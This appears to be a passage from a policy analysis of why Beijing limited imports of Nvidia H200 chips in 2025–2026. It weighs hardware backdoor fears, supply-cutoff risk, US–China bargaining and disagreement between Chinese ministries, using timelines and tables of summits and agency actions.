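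A stock of H200s in Hong Kong would mean that Beijing's terms had delayed some competition for Chinese chipmakers rather than removed it. The reported 600,000 H200s there, most of which Nvidia probably owns, have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. If Beijing let them all in at once, developers would get a lot of training capacity just as Huawei was trying to sell its new chips. If Beijing admitted them in batches of 10,000, officials could stop whenever domestic supply caught up.

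## Do security fears or bargaining with Washington explain the terms?

Security fears explain some of Beijing's terms, mainly which organisations may not buy the H200 and what data it may process. They explain the small batches less well and the Hong Kong condition hardly at all. There is little evidence that Beijing timed its approvals to suit its talks with Washington. Disagreement between Chinese ministries could account for the reversals, but nobody has reported specific ministries taking opposite sides on the H200.

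### The H20 affair

The security explanation starts with the H20, the weaker Nvidia chip that Washington let back into China in July 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is hidden access that lets an outsider take data from a device or control it. The regulator worried that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

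The regulator's public evidence was indirect. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, also mentions the lawmakers. But a proposal to put tracking into chips is poor evidence that they already have it and, if anything, suggests that they don't.

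US proposals gave Beijing a reason to worry about future chips. The Chips Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would have added location checks to controlled chips. About a week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. China's Ministry of State Security also warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips for key confidential posts.

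NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contain any of these and argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with deliberate government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good argument against building backdoors, but it would not help a Chinese official check whether a particular chip had one.

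A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Informal guidance did more damage to Nvidia. Over several weeks, authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

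Officials had other motives too. Lutnick said in a television interview on 15 July that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that senior Chinese officials found this insulting. Within a week, according to Notebookcheck, the internet regulator told ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. A source close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, said the remarks gave officials "one more reason to intensify" their push for Chinese chips. The security worry may have been sincere, but it also gave officials a convenient reason to do what they already wanted to do.

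### Does fear of tampering fit the terms?

Officials who feared hidden access would keep H200s away from sensitive organisations and data. They would probably also inspect the chips and require them to be kept offline. The reported terms do restrict who can use the chips and with what data. Bloomberg reported in January that Beijing was barring the H200 from the military, sensitive agencies and critical infrastructure, and The Information reported in July that the chip was limited to public data. Neither mentioned inspections or isolated networks.

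Every licensed H200, including those Beijing let in, passes through the United States on its way to China. Aaj TV reports unease in Beijing that somebody could tamper with the chips while they are in the United States, a worry that the H200's predecessor did not raise.

Nvidia's optional location software has caused concern too. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that it partly relies on network delay. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. At the speed of light in glass fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method could show that a chip had left Singapore for Beijing, but Hong Kong and Shenzhen would be hard to tell apart because their delays differ by only a fraction of a millisecond. Nvidia planned to offer the software first on its newer Blackwell chips, and insists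 that it can't switch chips off remotely.

Someone worried about backdoors might still allow 10,000 H200s in ByteDance's mainland data centre, depending on what the backdoor does. If it leaks data, capping the number of chips would help much less than limiting the data and disconnecting the cluster from the internet, because one compromised server may be enough to copy a valuable model. A training cluster can run without a public connection, so 10,000 chips working on public text might be an acceptable risk, and so might 100,000.

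Fear of remote shutdown explains small batches better than fear of spying does, because the damage from a kill switch would depend heavily on how many chips were installed. ByteDance could survive losing 10,000 H200s. But if China had installed every chip Washington had approved by May and someone disabled them, it would lose at least as much computing power as Huawei was expected to produce in 2026.

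Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* gives further evidence against tampering as the main motive. In December 2025, people familiar with Beijing's thinking listed three considerations for H200 purchases: purchases must not undermine self-sufficiency, officials might tie a company's quota to the domestic chips it bought, and they would convey the decision through private guidance. None of these concerned hidden access, but that may only be because planning and industry officials ran the meetings, rather than the internet regulator.

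Beijing also has a formal procedure for reviewing suspect technology. In March 2023 the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory maker, and seven weeks later ruled that Micron's products had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips. No such review of the H200 is known. Officials might have avoided one because a public ruling is hard to withdraw, but an agency convinced that the chip was dangerous would have had good reason to start one.

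### Fear that Washington will cut supply again

Xiang Ligang, a prominent Chinese technology commentator quoted by Geopolitechs, separates "usage security", which covers backdoors, from "supply security". On supply, Xiang complains, "The U.S. can approve sales today and ban them again tomorrow."

Washington did almost exactly this with the H20 in April 2025. The H200 arrangement has also looked fragile. In November 2026 the United States tightened its AI chip export rules in the same week as a Trump–Xi summit, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for months for H200 sales, resigned that month. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping, and AsiaOne reported doubts about the future of the whole licensing deal. However, Beijing's refusals had probably done more than Washington to cause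 the halt.

This fear is a less obvious reason for small batches. An export ban stops new deliveries, but a chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps running, at least until it needs spare parts or updated software. A company that expects a ban next year therefore has a reason to buy as many chips as possible now. Huawei similarly stockpiled foreign memory.

Fear of a supply cutoff better explains limits on what companies use the chips for. A developer that loses its supplier can finish a training project on the chips it has, but inference needs more chips as the number of users grows. If a popular service ran on H200s and Washington stopped sales, the company would have to move it quickly to Chinese chips. This gives Beijing a security reason to ask for domestic chips for inference while allowing some H200s for training.

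Training on H200s ties engineers to Nvidia's software, so an official worried about long-term dependence might want training to move to Chinese chips first. Allowing training on H200s suggests that Beijing accepted some dependence because its developers needed the chips. The supply account is then hard to distinguish from the rationing account, because in both Beijing limits imports to keep companies buying Chinese chips.

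### Is an H200 safer in Hong Kong?

Keeping the hardware in Hong Kong hardly reduces the risk of tampering, because the chips are the same and take the same route through the United States. A backdoor could leak ByteDance's model from Hong Kong as easily as from Shenzhen, and perhaps more easily, because the city's internet traffic does not pass through the mainland's filters. The benefit is that fewer Chinese users' records would end up on the chips, because mainland law restricts what data companies may send across the border.

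Keeping chips in Hong Kong gives no protection from American supply cuts either, because US export law treats the city as part of China. It may even give Washington more influence, because an American company such as Equinix would have to obey a US order about the chips in its Hong Kong data centres. A company that feared Washington would rather keep its H200s in its own building on the mainland.

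The condition could make China safer in one way. If the H200s are in Hong Kong, fewer mainland services will come to rely on them, so losing them would cause less disruption. But Beijing could limit that dependence more simply by approving fewer purchases.

### Did approvals follow the summits?

The bargaining explanation is that Beijing treats H200 imports as something to trade. Trump announced the sales personally and the US government takes a 25% cut of them, so letting the chips in would be a favour to the White House. If so, approvals should coincide with summits or American concessions, refusals should follow new American restrictions, and the negotiators should have discussed the chip.

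The table sets the main events side by side.

| Date | Between the two governments | What happened to the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces the sales, after a summit with Xi earlier in the autumn | Beijing does not commit itself |
| January 2026 | Washington eases its licensing policy | Customs block, then conditional approval for over 400,000 chips |
| 14–15 May | Trump visits Beijing | No deliveries; buyers have pulled back after guidance from Beijing |
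| Early July | No summit | Reports of a plan for limited purchases |
| July to August | No summit | About 20,000 chips reach ByteDance and Tencent |
| Late September | Xi visits Washington | No large-scale approval reported |
| 16–17 November | Washington tightens chip export rules | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping |
| 18–19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | No release of the stored chips reported |

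The events of May fit the bargaining explanation least well. Beijing could have released chips as an obvious gift during Trump's visit, yet companies were backing away from their orders. Restrictions loosened most clearly in July and August, between summits. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips, but this conflicts with the reported August deliveries and Nvidia's sales figures.

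Timing alone can't show that the August batches were preparation for Xi's visit to Washington, about five weeks after the Financial Times reported them. The May and September summits were 133 days apart, and the September and November ones 55, so any Chinese decision between the first and the last would have fallen within 67 days of a summit. We also don't know when Beijing made its decisions, only when reporters heard about them. The July report said that officials had spoken to the companies "in recent weeks", which could mean June.

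The timing of the H20 summons fits a trade tactic, a security concern and a response to an insult equally well, so it can't establish which of them explains the summons. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington's reversal on the chip. It also came about a week after the AI Action Plan and 16 days after Lutnick's interview.

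### Did the leaders discuss the chip?

Reports of what the leaders discussed would be better evidence than dates, but the only clear reports concern May, and they appear to conflict. Trump said the H200 had come up, but the US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to Stan. Both could be right, because asking why China isn't buying a licensed chip is different from negotiating over American controls. If so, the Americans probably raised the H200 and got no commitment.

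The origin of the deal is also unclear. AsiaOne calls it a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", which suggests that China had asked for the chips. In 2025, US officials similarly described the H20's release as part of the trade negotiations. Geopolitechs notes that China's commerce ministry denied having requested it. The ministry acknowledged a wider exchange, though, in which China approved some exports of controlled goods and the United States lifted some restrictions.

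Beijing had a reason to keep the chips out of that exchange, since Washington could have demanded something in return if China had asked for the H200. By showing little interest, Beijing could treat the licences as a decision the Americans had made for their own benefit. This version of the bargaining account is more plausible than one in which approvals are gifts, and it fits the long refusal better. But it does not explain why Beijing then let in 10,000 chips per company.

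The sums were also small for a concession between governments. The first 20,000 chips would bring Washington at most $135 million in duty. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the two sides were discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods. Releasing the reported stock of 600,000 H200s, worth about $16 billion, would be a more serious offer. Beijing may be holding it back for that purpose, but nobody has reported such an offer.

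Washington may not concede much in return for Chinese orders of the H200. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reports that Trump's cabinet was divided over chips reaching China when the leaders met in November. The Treasury and the State Department had helped draft the new curbs, so a large Chinese order would have pleased some officials and alarmed others. Nvidia could also probably sell at least some of the stock elsewhere.

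Beijing has stronger ways to put pressure on Washington than restricting H200 imports. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new curbs. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Stopping it would be more valuable to Beijing than US permission to buy a chip it is already refusing.

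The Hong Kong condition could be part of a bargain with Washington. If Chinese companies bought H200s and kept them in Hong Kong, Nvidia would get its sales and Washington would collect its duty without large numbers of chips entering the mainland. But Chinese companies bought far fewer H200s than Washington had licensed, so if Beijing meant the arrangement to please Trump, it did not get companies to use it much.

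The coming summit and truce deadline offer a better test of the two explanations than the events of 2026 so far. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce must be extended by 10 January 2027. If Beijing released a large number of H200s as part of that extension, especially if either side announced the link, the bargaining explanation would look much stronger.

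### Why approve purchases one at a time?

Case-by-case approval suits a government that may want to change course quickly. A published quota would let companies plan their purchases for the year, and cutting it would be a visible act that Washington might respond to. When officials decide on each batch separately, they can stop imports without an announcement by not approving the next one, and a spokesperson can truthfully say that the policy has not changed.

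Vague wording, such as January's instruction to buy only when "necessary", gives officials the same freedom while buyers bear the risk. Some Chinese server makers had reportedly already placed non-refundable orders by then, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Nvidia disputed this, saying it did not take payment for undelivered chips.

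According to Geopolitechs, an analyst at a semiconductor design firm predicted in December 2025 that Beijing would be more likely to approve imports if relations with Washington eased, and might reject them to signal toughness if relations worsened. Case-by-case approval would let Beijing do this, but it would be equally useful to an official who wanted to watch Huawei's output before admitting more chips, or to see how ByteDance used its first batch. It is also a poor way to send signals, because Washington cannot easily tell a deliberate refusal from an administrative delay. The approval system is therefore consistent with bargaining but is not much evidence for it.

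### Do the ministries want different things?

China's agencies have different jobs, so they might well disagree about the H200. The industry ministry looks after chipmakers, the internet regulator handles data security, and the commerce ministry deals with foreign companies and trade talks. The NDRC, the planning body, has to weigh AI development against self-sufficiency. If these agencies do disagree, policy should reverse with little warning, and the terms should include something each of them wants.

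The policy did reverse several times, and reporters have described what individual bodies did:

| Body | The H20 in 2025 | The H200 from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet regulator | Summoned Nvidia; told companies to halt orders | Questioned Nvidia's location software |
| Industry ministry | Repeated the regulator's warnings in private | Met companies to assess demand |
| NDRC | Urged companies to avoid the chip | Met companies to assess demand; later decided on each purchase |
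| Commerce ministry | Denied that China had requested the chip's release | Said it was "not aware" of reported purchases |

Most of the evidence is of agencies cooperating. The internet regulator, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) acted together against the H20, and a source quoted by Fudzilla called them a "coalition". The NDRC and the industry ministry also held the December meetings on the H200 together. The NDRC opposed the H20 in 2025 and approved purchases of the H200, a better chip, in 2026, so its own change of position can explain part of the reversal.

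There are some signs of disagreement within the Chinese government. While regulators were pressing companies to drop the H20, other ministries remained welcoming to Huang when he visited China in July 2025, according to TechCentral.ie. Huang met the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, but receiving foreign executives politely is part of Wang's job and does not show that he wanted Chinese companies to buy more H20s.

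The best evidence on the H200 is Aaj TV's report in May of mounting pressure in Beijing to block or tightly vet the orders. Pressure to block them implies that somebody had been prepared to let them through, but Aaj TV did not identify the officials on either side.

No source describes the terms as a settlement between these bodies, but they would fit one. The limit to public data would satisfy the internet regulator, and Chinese chips for inference would satisfy the industry ministry. The NDRC would control each purchase, and companies could use Hong Kong for the chips that nobody would allow into the mainland. But one office concerned about both data and domestic chips could have written the same terms by itself.

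Rivalry between ministries could also explain almost any outcome. A ban on the H200 would have looked like a win for security officials, and admitting 400,000 like a win for officials who wanted faster AI development. Batches of 10,000 look like a compromise. Testing this explanation would require evidence from before the outcome, such as two bodies giving the same company contradictory instructions or a named official arguing for a different limit.

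The events of January come closest, since Beijing gave its first conditional approvals only two weeks after the customs block. But officials were still working out the conditions, so Beijing may have frozen imports while it decided the terms. It could have done that without any dispute between its ministries.
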